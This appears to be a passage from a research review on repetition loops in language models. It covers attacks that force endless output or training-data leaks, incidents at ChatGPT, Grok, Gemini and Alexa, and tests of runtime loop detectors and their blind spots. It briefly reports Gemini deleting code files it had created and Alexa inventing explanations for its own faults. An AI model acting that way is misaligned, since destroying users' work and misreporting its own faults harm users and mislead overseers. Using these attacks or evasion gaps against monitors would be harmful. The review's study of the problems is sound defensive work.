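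A second measure tracks how attention divides between the prompt and the reply. It stayed fairly flat during excessive reflection but changed steadily as loops developed. Zhang and colleagues interpret the change as a growing focus on recent output, which would match what Duan and colleagues observed in looping models. However, Zhang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the direction, because its text defines the measure as the prompt's share of attention while its formula sums attention to the reply.

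The GLM results suggest that the text is right. After 4,000 tokens of looping, the measure reached 44 times the value for evenly spread attention. By then the reply filled almost the whole context, so only a short prompt's share of attention could be 44 times an even share. At least in GLM, then, attention to the prompt seems to grow during loops.

To test whether abnormal attention helps cause the failures, the researchers pushed it back towards its normal pattern whenever a classifier predicted a failure. The loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2% on average. Accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by 0.8 points in one model and rose in the other four. The lower loop rate is evidence that abnormal attention contributes, but nearly three quarters of the loops remained, and in Qwen3.6-27B the rate fell by only 2.4 points.

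The classifier's estimate of the chance of a runaway response often rose before any repetition began. In successful LoopLLM attacks, it reached 50% by token 997 on average, while repetition started around token 2,141. But the runaway examples came from attacks and from questions with missing information, whereas the normal ones came from standard tests, so the classifier may partly be detecting the kind of prompt. One attack never made GLM-4.7-Flash loop in testing, yet the classifier labelled every response to it as excessive reflection. The researchers see this as an internal sign of overthinking that never became a loop, but the classifier could equally be detecting the attack prompt.

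### A new failure or an old one?

The evidence suggests that looping attacks mostly trigger a failure that models are already prone to. Hammouri and colleagues first encountered endless loops by accident, in a system that looks up documents before answering. When they later asked such systems nonsensical questions about a collection of company emails, roughly 0.1% of the questions produced endless loops. In every case, the retrieved text already contained repeats, such as email headers.

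In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, the same researchers ran an automated search for three-token inputs that would make Llama 3.1 8B write a given token twice. Of the 10,000 inputs the search produced, 1,512 led to endless repetition. The search rewarded only the first two copies, so the later ones came from the model's own tendency to repeat.

LoopLLM's results support the same conclusion. Cycles of a single randomly chosen token still succeeded on 64 to 86% of requests in two models. Once the cycle's tokens became the most probable, their probabilities rose further and then levelled off, as self-reinforcement predicts.

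Newer and larger models can also produce very long outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sampled artificial prompts and searched for the most extreme responses. They found severe over-generation in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they tested those two only for length, not repetition. The probabilities they report apply to the artificial prompts, not to everyday use.

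Optimisation still matters because it makes reaching the limit common, whereas at most 4% of ordinary requests did so in the main LoopLLM tests. Greedy decoding usually causes the most loops, but the attack on GLM-4 9B succeeded more often at temperature 0.6 (84% of requests) than under greedy decoding (68%). Sampling can start a loop by picking one of its tokens by chance, while greedy decoding can't start one until such a token is the most probable choice. The scoring also favoured sampling, which had 16 different chances to succeed, because 16 greedy attempts should all be the same.

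Single-token loops are hard to reconcile with divergence. The single-token LoopLLM attack kept Llama 2 7B writing for 1,930 tokens on average, well past the 1,000 or so repeats that activated its sink neurons in the tests by Yona and colleagues. The main measure was length, so some of these replies may have diverged into other text. The chosen token may also be one of those that never become sinks.

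### Low entropy in loops, high entropy before leaks

Output from the single-token LoopLLM attack had an average entropy of 0.082, compared with 0.278 for normal replies. Ko and colleagues instead reported high entropy just before leaked text. The difference makes sense because an endless-output attack works by keeping the model in a loop, and a model that leaves the loop could generate the end token. Extracting training data with a repeated-word attack requires the model to stop repeating. A single response could show both patterns, with low entropy while the word repeats and a spike when the repetition stops.

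Long output doesn't require low entropy, though. Miao and colleagues optimised inputs to make reasoning models express self-doubt, and deliberately raised the entropy of their predictions. On school mathematics problems, the average response from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, a 31.5-fold increase. The same attack lengthened QwQ-32B's responses by a factor of only 3.3.

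Raised entropy is consistent with models reconsidering their work. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "check" were common among the most uncertain tokens in reasoning text. A monitor that flags only the near-zero entropy of a loop could therefore miss an attack based on self-doubt, and one that flags high entropy could mistake it for an approaching leak.

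## Reports from systems in use: loops without an attacker

If looping attacks mostly trigger a failure that models already have, that failure should also appear in ordinary use. Since 2024, users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Alexa have reported loops or gibberish after harmless requests. These reports show that degeneration persists in commercial products and has more than one cause. They don't show how common it is, because people tend to post only the strange replies, and only the companies hold the logs. They also rarely reveal a mechanism, since operators tend to announce a fix without explaining the fault.

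### Gibberish from ChatGPT and Grok

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce invented words and unfinished sentences, and it continued for hours, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's incident page, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributes the problem to a change meant to improve the service, which introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose slightly wrong numbers, so the words made no sense. OpenAI traced the errors to inference kernels (the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics processors) that gave incorrect results on certain hardware configurations.

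Of the four incidents, this one has the best-established cause, though the only evidence for it is the operator's own account. The page is too brief to show whether the errors changed the model's probabilities or only which token was chosen. If they changed only the choice, the probabilities would have looked normal at the first wrong token and become unusual afterwards, as the model continued from nonsense. Few errors would be needed, because each would affect everything after it. A fault that replaced one token in twenty would put about ten wrong tokens in a 200-token reply.

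Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a similar problem in August 2026. Users of a version called Grok Lite received strings of real but unrelated words. McKay (2026) reports in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* that one user asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". The news site TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault.

The cause is unknown, and the only explanation on record is that this was a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents those words as a company statement, but McKay reports that they came from the Grok account on X, in reply to a complaint, and suggests that a chatbot can't explain why it is malfunctioning. Even if an employee wrote the reply, "generation glitch" only restates the symptom. The reply also pointed to a status page, which showed no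 incidents, and advised users to regenerate the answer, though some still got gibberish after refreshing the page. The output resembles ChatGPT's in 2024, which might suggest another numerical fault, but a temperature set far too high could produce similar output.

### Gemini's self-criticism

Between June and early August 2025, users reported Google's Gemini looping on statements such as "I am a failure" while working on tasks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In one June case it also deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. In its best-known reply, after several failed attempts to fix a programming error, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and eventually all possible and impossible universes, then wrote "I am a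 disgrace" 86 times, PC Gamer reported.

On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that partial fixes were already out. That figure is only a loose upper limit. In a service with a million requests a day, 1% would be 10,000.

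Neither statement identifies a cause, since a "bug" could lie in the training, the decoding or the software around the model. The text fits the loops Duan and colleagues saw in reasoning models, where rewording came before exact repetition. Gemini's sentences kept the same opening but changed their endings, until the endings disappeared. Self-reinforcement would produce this pattern, but a screenshot doesn't show the probabilities behind it. Some users suggested that encouragement got Gemini working again, but any new message changes the context, so a neutral one might have worked just as well.

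### Alexa's "la la la"

In September and early October 2026, users reported that Amazon's voice assistant repeated the syllable "la" for several minutes at a time (McNeal, 2026, *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*). This happened on several models of Echo speaker, apparently without any special command, and in some cases stopped by itself (Ben, 2026, *Alexa+ hängt fest*). Amazon confirmed the bug and said that it affected a small number of people using Alexa+, the version built on generative AI, and that a fix was coming, but it did not give a cause (PCWPlus, *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*).

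At least two parts of a voice assistant could fail in this way: the language model that writes the reply and the text-to-speech model that turns it into sound. One user said the repeated syllable also appeared in the conversation's transcript. If the transcript records the reply before it is converted to speech, the loop began in the language model. But this is a single report, and Amazon has not said how the transcript relates to the fault.

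An earlier Alexa problem did come from the speech stage. In the summer of 2026, Echo speakers made breathing and growling noises, most reliably when users asked for long sequences of numbers. Android Authority reported that Amazon attributed the noises to its text-to-speech engine and fixed them. The text of the count may have been correct, in which case a monitor that checked only the text would have missed the fault.

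Alexa's explanations didn't help in either case. When a user asked about the noises, it attributed them to "something in my environment", according to TechRadar. After the "la" episode, it suggested another source of sound or a mishearing. A language model will produce a plausible answer to such a question even when it has no information about the fault.

### What developers run into

Developers who build products on Gemini meet repetition often enough for Google to publish advice on it. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* lists several kinds:

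| What repeats | When it can happen | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphens in a table | The contents are long and the model tries to line up the columns | Ask for three hyphens per column, or raise the temperature |
| Line breaks in structured output | The prompt contains certain codes for special characters | Replace the codes with ordinary characters |
| Text in structured output | The model writes the fields in a different order from the required format | Leave the order out of the prompt and make every field compulsory |
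| Calls to outside tools | The model loses track of its earlier reasoning, or has to use a tool that is unavailable | Have the model begin its reasoning with a short recap of progress |
| Other text | The model can't resolve the request | Raise the temperature or ask for a brief answer |

Google treats repetition as more than one fault, though it gives no rates or experiments to support these diagnoses. For several of them it recommends a temperature of at least 0.8, which is consistent with the decoding experiments. This doesn't always prevent loops. The forum post *Gemini-2.5-flash repeats tokens until max-tokens reached in structured output* describes one at temperature 1.0, after a request for a recipe.

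Chance also makes these faults hard to investigate. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash generates repetitive text*, a developer posting as angusma reported getting a loop that ran to the token limit, then a normal answer when they sent the same request again. TechCrunch's failure to reproduce the Grok gibberish is therefore weak evidence that the fault was gone.

Repeated line breaks also occur in models other than Gemini. Together AI, which hosts open models, lists them as a common symptom in *Troubleshooting structured output generation*. JSON allows any amount of blank space between elements, so a program that only checks whether the output is valid so far would let the line breaks continue indefinitely.

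The hyphens have a different explanation. In Markdown, a line of hyphens separates a table's header from its rows. Three per column are enough, but a model that lines up its columns needs as many hyphens as the longest cell has characters. For a cell of 2,000 characters, it has to write 2,000 hyphens before writing the cell. Barbero and colleagues' findings on long runs of one token suggest that the model may be unable to determine when to stop.

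One developer's account of this fault looks like divergence without an attacker. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash break when working with long tables*, the models got stuck repeating hyphens, which the task seemed to require, and eventually returned "random content". The developer doesn't say whether any of it was copied from training data. Removing the surplus hyphens from earlier messages restored normal tables, which suggests the models were copying their own previous formatting.

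### Why tables and lists cause loops

Models that transcribe scanned documents show the problem more clearly, because their output can be checked against the page. *DharmaOCR* reports several examples. In a table of antibiotic tests, the model began alternating the numbers 2 and 1 and never stopped. In a financial report, it copied a block of lines on profit and earnings correctly, then kept repeating it. In a table of contents, it kept writing the dots that lead to a page number and never reached the number.

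Such pages already contain short cycles for induction heads to copy, because every row has the same separators and often the same few values. The rows also give the model little help in keeping its place. In a story, the previous sentence usually limits what can come next, but after one number in a table almost any other number is plausible. The model has to find the right cell in the image, and if it fails, the pattern of the last few cells is the strongest remaining guide. Dots and blank form fields are worse still, because the text doesn't indicate how many there should be. This explanation fits the examples and the research on copying, but *DharmaOCR* did not test it by altering the pages.

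A correct transcription can be just as repetitive. Suppose a page from an account book has 30 rows with three zeros in each. If every zero, vertical bar and line break is one token, each row takes eight tokens and the table takes 240. Only six of its 237 runs of four tokens are distinct, so it scores 1 − 6/237, or about 0.97, on the n-gram measure. The hundred-word loop about the lamp scored 0.96. The zeros can be verified only by comparing the transcription with the page.

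### Measured rates and costs

*DharmaOCR* counted an output as degenerate if it contained repeated runs and reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. This rule avoids flagging most correct tables, but it detects a loop only after the model has reached the limit. On 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, the degeneration rate among open models without extra training ranged from 0.6% to 34%. Several of the worst models were built specifically for transcription, including DeepSeek-OCR at 22% and GLM-OCR at 12%. The paper claims lower degeneration than commercial systems but gives no degeneration rates for them.

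To measure how much time the loops added, the researchers ran three batches of documents through a 7-billion-parameter model, with up to 30 requests at a time. They calculated how long each batch would have taken if every looping request had lasted as long as an average normal one. This would have cut the time from 21.7 to 19.5 minutes in the first batch, from 11.2 to 10.8 in the second and from 7.3 to 4.2 in the third. The third result is a worst case, because only loops were running for almost three minutes at the end. A busy service would have filled the free capacity with new requests.

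Normal requests also took 15% to 71% longer, on average, when a loop was running alongside them. Loops occupy memory that other requests could use, so some slowdown is likely. But a request that takes a long time for any other reason is more likely to overlap with a loop, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

### Training on rejected loops

The remedy in *DharmaOCR* has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers to the same page, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

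−log σ(βg), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here g is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and β sets the scale. At the start, g is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and g reaches 20, the loss falls to 0.13. The researchers collected 49,170 pairs and deliberately kept looping outputs among the rejected answers.

Unlike a penalty on every repeated word, this method can in principle teach a model to distinguish correct repetition from a loop, because the preferred answer for a repetitive table is itself repetitive. The table gives the percentage of pages that degenerated:

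| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60 | 3.23 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96 | 16.13 | 4.03 |

DPO reduced looping in all five models, and that consistency is more convincing than any single figure. The paper's headline reduction, 87.6% for Nanonets, is a drop from eight looping pages to one. The paper's tables differ by one page on olmOCR's final rate, which one of them gives as 0.60%. The Gemma result is more reliable because it rests on more pages, 80 before DPO and 20 after. The study doesn't compare these results with DPO without the looping examples, so part of the gain may come from a general improvement in transcription. Fine-tuning alone made the smaller Qwen model loop more often, and DPO did not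 bring it back to its original rate. Loops are so rare in the better models that even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms.

Compressing a model can undo the gain. To save memory, the researchers also rounded most of the weights in their trained models to fewer bits. With an 8-bit floating-point format, Nanonets still looped on one of the 496 pages. With 4-bit weights it looped on 55, although the training and the documents were the same. The same change raised olmOCR's count only from two pages to eight. So a loop that appears after an update may come from how an operator runs the model, even if nobody has retrained it or sent it an unusual request.

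## Tests of detectors: can signs of degeneration serve as a runtime monitor?

An operator who cannot prevent every loop can still monitor for them. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish three jobs for a monitor: classifying a finished response, raising an alarm during a failure, and warning before a failure begins. How much the timing matters depends on the failure. Stopping a loop a few hundred tokens late still saves most of the wasted computation, but an alarm raised after a model has released someone's phone number is too late to protect that person.

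### Why timing needs its own test

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. De Negri and colleagues show that AUROC is a poor measure for loop detectors. They tested a rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches its length limit. Every loop in their data ran to the limit and very few healthy responses did, so the rule scored above 0.998 on all three models, even though it flags loops too late to save any tokens.

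They also took working detectors and rearranged the scores within each response, which left AUROC unchanged. The first alarm came before the loop in about 95% of cases when they shuffled the scores, but in 1 or 2% when they kept only the highest score in each response.

In their own method, they first set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set raise a false alarm. They then measure when the first alarm comes relative to the onset, which they define as the first token of the first loop.

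The three models were open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each answered 3,630 prompts ten times at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None of the prompts were attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the loops, and people checked the labels in the test sets. On new prompts from the sources used to train the detectors, 3.2% of Apertus's responses looped, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's. On two further sources, programming contests and medical questions, the rates were 0.2% to 1.1%.

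The table gives the share of first alarms that came before the onset, then the median position, in tokens, of the first alarm. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at one layer. An adapted probe also includes small trained adjustments to the layers below it, so the operator has to run those layers a second time.

| Signal | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
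| Random alarms | 25%, 985 after | 34%, 632 after | 17%, 1,254 after |
| Repeated runs of tokens | 14%, 187 after | 30%, 156 after | 7%, 156 after |
| Share of duplicates in recent text | 30%, 148 after | 36%, 231 after | 20%, 192 after |
| Low entropy | 11%, 536 after | 12%, 964 after | 8%, 496 after |
| Probe | 66%, 172 before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| Adapted probe | 72%, 232 before | 58%, 182 before | 39%, 44 after |

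Random alarms serve as a baseline, since some will precede a loop by chance. They caught only about a third of the loops. On Llama, repeated runs and low entropy also missed nearly a fifth of the loops, and the table leaves out those missed loops.

### Repeated runs and compression

A check for repeated text needs only the output, so a customer of a closed service can run one. It cannot warn of a loop in advance, because nothing has repeated until the first cycle is complete, but it can still help stop one early. In Apertus, the typical loop ran for 3,276 tokens before reaching the limit, so stopping at an alarm after 187 tokens would have avoided about 94% of it.

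Counting repeated runs of tokens catches much more looping text when the runs are longer. When De Negri and colleagues allowed only 1% of healthy responses to raise an alarm, counting repeats of four-token runs flagged 18% to 45% of the looping text, depending on the model, while counting repeats of 64-token runs flagged 50% to 78%. Four-token runs recur often in healthy writing, so their threshold has to be much higher.

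*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses a faster rule, which flags a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the text, so it needs between 15 and 120 tokens of looping. Three consecutive rows of zeros in an account book would also trigger it, and changing one word in each cycle would defeat it. Zhang and colleagues allow for small substitutions when they label loops, but they count only responses that reach the length limit, so their rule identifies a loop too late to stop it.

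A compression check has the same strengths and weaknesses, since text becomes more compressible only once it repeats. No detector study discussed here tested a compression check at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the results would probably resemble those for the share of duplicates. That measure worked best over windows of 1,024 tokens or more, which mostly measure how repetitive the whole response has been. Its alarms therefore flagged a good deal of text long before the loop, but were not much better than chance at warning of it.

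Software for running agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) already includes simple checks. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph stops an agent after a set number of steps, 25 by default. AutoGen can stop one after a set number of messages or tokens, or when a basic pattern is matched, and OpenHands checks for five patterns that indicate an agent is stuck. None of the three uses the model's internal state. A step limit does not detect repetition, since it also stops agents that are making progress.

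*CURA* (2026) tried a more specific rule on agents that operate a computer. The rule flags an agent if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times over more than 40 steps, and at most 8 of its last 20 actions are new. It agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs. But it flagged legitimate work, such as formatting the cells of a table one at a time, and missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches. The paper concludes that a practical check also needs a measure of progress, such as whether a file has changed.

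A monitor's performance can depend as much on its alarm threshold as on its detection rule. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that represents an agent's run as moves between a small number of states and raises an alarm when the agent cycles among them too often. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. A high share of correct alarms is easier to reach when most runs fail. On traces from one coding agent, the monitor's lift was 1.02, which normally means its alarms were correct only 1.02 times as often as random ones.

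### Entropy takes longer to show a loop

An entropy alarm needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use one only if the service returns them. De Negri and colleagues found it slower than every other signal they compared except random alarms. Entropy falls only when the model starts copying the previous cycle, and even then the monitor has to wait, because healthy text also contains short passages in which every token is nearly certain.

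With false alarms limited to 1%, averaging entropy over 64 tokens flagged less than 2% of the looping text in every model. Waiting to average over 256 tokens raised this to 67% in Apertus and 35% in Mistral, but Llama stayed below 2%. A simpler version that needs only the probability of the chosen token, rather than the full distribution, gave similar results. With the 5% limit used in the table, the simpler version's typical delays were 347 to 945 tokens.

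Low entropy can also accompany sound reasoning, so the monitor in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) combines uncertainty with a direct measure of repetition and with changes in confidence. This is a sensible use of entropy, because entropy alone adds little when repetition appears in the text before it shows up in the entropy.

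### Correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, use the probabilities differently. At each position they take the logarithm of every token's probability, which gives a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Two positions count as a recurrence if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold ε. If S(ε) is the share of all pairs of positions that meet this condition, then for small ε

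S(ε) ∝ εᵈ

and d is the correlation dimension.

Articles from a philosophy encyclopaedia had an average dimension of 6.27, while deliberately repetitive texts averaged 1.83. Halving the threshold therefore cuts the number of recurrences by a factor of about 77 in the articles (2 to the power 6.27) but only 3.6 in the repetitive texts. During a loop, the model returns to almost the same probabilities in every cycle, so many pairs remain close however strict the threshold.

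The dimension may also pick up failures that involve no repetition. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal, repetitive, incoherent and bland answers to 20 questions, then measured them with a 10-billion-parameter model:

| Kind of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

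Perplexity fell for repetitive and bland answers but rose for incoherent ones, whereas the dimension fell for all three. These results are averages over deliberately bad model-written texts, which may not resemble real failures.

It would also be hard to choose one threshold for every kind of text. Program code has a dimension of about 5, lower than the encyclopaedia's average. One encyclopaedia article, on process theism, contains a long list of obscure scholars. Measured with five of the seven models tested, its dimension was between 3.1 and 4.4. An alarm set to catch the repetitive answers could easily flag this human-written article.

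The measure requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which an operator has but customers of closed services usually do not. Calculating it also requires comparing every pair of positions, or about 50 million comparisons for a text of 10,000 tokens. Du and Tanaka-Ishii made the calculation more than ten times faster without using extra memory. Rounding the model's weights to four bits changed the result by less than 3% on average.

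They scored finished texts and did not test a live alarm, so their results don't show how soon one would fire or how often it would be wrong. The evidence is stronger for using the dimension of the output to compare models. When they gave eight models a list of random names to continue, this measure ranked the models in almost the same order as a separate test of long writing, with a rank correlation of 0.952.

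### Hidden activations

Detectors that read a model's internal activity need access to the network while it runs, so only the operator can use them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Loop*, built one on the observation that a looping model's activity repeats along with its text. For each token, they record which neurons are active across all layers, compare this pattern with those at every other token, and keep the highest share of matching neurons. This share stayed around 0.85 in normal text and rose above 0.95 in loops. A small classifier uses these values to detect whether the response is looping.

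The classifier was tested on six open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Gemma families. The loops came from nonsense prompts, and the normal responses came partly from real user conversations and partly from nonsense prompts that had not caused a loop. Including those failed prompts was a good precaution because it meant the classifier could not succeed just by recognising nonsense.

On average, the detector caught 83% of loops and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal responses. It caught every loop in the smaller Vicuna model and 99% in Llama 3 8B, but only 60% in Llama 2 7B and 50% in Llama 2 13B. Accuracy, the paper's preferred measure, was still 95% for Llama 2 13B because most test responses were normal, even though the detector missed half of the loops.

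The classifier starts only after about 400 tokens, and 78% of responses in a large collection of conversations are no longer than that. Yu and colleagues do not report how long after the start of a loop it raises an alarm, so their results support its use for detection but do not show whether it can give early warning. Each decision took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 14 to 25 milliseconds for GPT-4o to generate a token.

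The probes in the first table are simpler, and on Apertus and Llama they flagged most loops before they began. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain some information about a coming loop. However, part of the signal may be response length. In these two models, loops usually began at lengths that most healthy responses never reached, and the probes flagged healthy responses more often as those responses got longer.

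The warnings also became less reliable on unfamiliar material. On the two sources that De Negri and colleagues kept out of training, the ordinary probe's typical alarm came after the loop had started in all three models. The adapted probe for Llama gave advance warning of 95% of the loops in programming problems but only 2% of those in medical questions. On familiar material, limiting false alarms to 1% of healthy responses also delayed the typical first alarm until after the loop had started in every model.

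### Adding up evidence before a loop

Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops in reasoning models from the period when sentences restate the same content but do not yet repeat word for word. They left out loops of digits, since a correct calculation can also produce long repeating sequences. Their detector averages the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and uses a linear classifier to turn the average into a score x. It then adds up the evidence with a cumulative-sum test:

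Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in responses that do not loop. Suppose r is −1 and seven sentences score −1.5, 0, −1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The running total is then 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the threshold is 4 and the total must stay above it for three sentences, the alarm goes off at the seventh sentence. A single unusual sentence would raise the total without setting off the alarm.

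Each model's test set was a balanced sample of at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses, generated with greedy decoding. Early detection is the share of looping responses in which the alarm came before any verbatim repetition. The last column shows the average advance warning for those early detections only.

| Model | Early detection | False positives | Tokens of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1,664 |
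| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1,872 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1,865 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.74 | 0.28 | 1,421 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1,456 |

Requiring the total to stay high for several sentences reduced false alarms. Without this condition, early detection rose to between 0.72 and 0.86, but the detector wrongly flagged 40% to 62% of normal responses.

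More than a thousand tokens of warning would be very useful, but some of these warnings may be accidental. On Phi-4-reasoning, 28% of normal responses set off the alarm, so a similar share of looping responses might have set it off early for reasons unrelated to the loop. The detector clearly does better than that, but the 0.74 figure overstates how much better.

The false-positive rates are also surprisingly high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold. They put it at or above the highest total reached by any of the 50 normal responses they sampled per model. If new responses resembled those 50, only about one in 51 should exceed their maximum, so the calibration responses were probably unrepresentative. Using the normal average as r may add to the problem, because the total then doesn't tend to fall during ordinary reasoning and can drift upwards in a long response. A slightly higher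 r would make the total tend to fall.

### How many alarms are right?

A detector's false-positive rate does not tell an operator what share of its alarms are false. That share also depends on how often the model loops. If a fraction π of responses loop, the detector catches a fraction d of them, and it flags a fraction f of normal responses, then

share of alarms that are right = πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)f]

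Duan and colleagues report both rates per response, so the rates fit this formula. For Phi-4-reasoning, d is 0.74 and f is 0.28. If 1% of responses loop, the detector would give about 7 correct early warnings and 277 false alarms per 1,000 responses, so about 2.6% of its alarms would be right. If 20% loop, it would give 148 correct warnings and 224 false alarms, so about 40% would be right.

Early detection does not count alarms that come after the repetition starts. If 1 response in 100 loops, only 3.5% of alarms would be right even if every remaining loop set off a late alarm. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 28% to about 0.75%.

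Detectors that detect a loop after it has started do much better. At the average rates from Yu and colleagues, about 24% of alarms would be correct if 1 response in 100 looped, and 89% if 1 in 5 did. These figures assume that ordinary loops are as easy to recognise as those caused by the nonsense prompts in that study.

The held-out tests by De Negri and colleagues need no such assumption, because the loops arose naturally. In roughly 12,000 responses from Llama, the ordinary probe caught essentially all of the 133 loops and wrongly flagged about 36, or 0.3%, of the healthy responses. Nearly 80% of its alarms were therefore correct, although only a fifth of those came before the loop began. Apertus looped only 24 times, so with a similar number of false alarms, about 40% of the alarms were correct. The same thresholds had produced about 5% false alarms on the familiar sources, so the false-alarm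 rate also varies with the traffic, and an operator would need to measure it on real requests.

### Which signal suits which failure

A low-entropy alarm suits loops, since a looping model assigns almost all the probability to one token at each step. A high-entropy alarm might suit divergence, since Ko and colleagues observed that entropy rose before leaked text. Neither alarm will necessarily trigger when a model recites a book fluently.

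| Failure | Signal that might reveal it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word loop | Repeated runs, low entropy, similar activations | Tables, code, requested repetition |
| Reconsideration in new words | Hidden states | Hard problems that need several attempts |
| Divergence before a leak | A rise in entropy after long repetition | Any change of subject |
| Fluent copying | Matches with a store of known text | Legitimate quotations |

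No study discussed here has tested an entropy alarm for leakage on held-out traffic. In the repetition test by Ko and colleagues, if an alarm had fired at every divergence, only one of about 390 alarms would have preceded an exact copy. A higher entropy threshold might improve that ratio, but a single leak is not enough data to choose one.

When the sink neurons respond to a repeated word, its hidden states become abnormally large, so a monitor could flag any such states after the first token. It might also catch inputs that produce large states without exact repetition. This monitor hasn't been tested for detecting leakage either, and its usefulness would depend on how often harmless text also produces large states.

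A text rule might be enough to stop the repeated-word attack. The operator could end a response whenever a run of several hundred identical tokens is followed by a different one, since the user asked for the repetition and whatever comes after it is probably useless. The monitor would not have to distinguish leaks from nonsense. But the rule would also cut off a table whose header line contains hundreds of hyphens, and it would miss leaks that begin without repetition.

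Correlation dimension seems a poor choice for detecting copied text. In the test with the list of obscure scholars, the article's dimension was 6.7 and 8.5 for the two models that recalled the names correctly, and below 4.5 for the five that invented names. An alarm for low values would have flagged the models that had not memorised the names. This was only one article, but the result fits the broader problem that accurate recall is not a form of degeneration.

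Fluent copying needs a different check. An operator that has the model's training data could index it and search the output for long matches, as Nasr and colleagues did with public text. This would find exact copies regardless of the prompt, but not paraphrases.

### Harmless repetition, evasion and mixed causes

Harmless repetition is a serious problem for every signal that reacts to loops. De Negri and colleagues labelled requested repetition, lists and exhaustive searches as healthy, but they did not test separately whether their probes could distinguish these from loops. Even a capable model that sees the whole response can make this mistake. Their reviewers overturned 17 of about 1,000 cases that Claude Sonnet 5 had labelled as loops, and most of the 17 were lists or searches that were still making progress. An operator could reduce such errors by running a check that takes little compute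 and having a second model read the request whenever that check flags a loop.

A false alarm matters less if the response to it is mild. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that lets the model continue after an alarm. It splits the model's reasoning at blank lines and applies a linear classifier to the hidden state at the end of each part. After two consecutive flagged parts, or five if the parts are short, it removes the repetitive text, adds an instruction and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to finish.

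On school mathematics problems, cutting off the output alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%, and letting the model continue after the cut restored accuracy to about 90%. How much the method shortened the output depended on temperature. On graduate-level science questions, it shortened this model's output by 54% with greedy decoding and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. At temperature 0.6, it shortened the output by 14% with no loss of accuracy.

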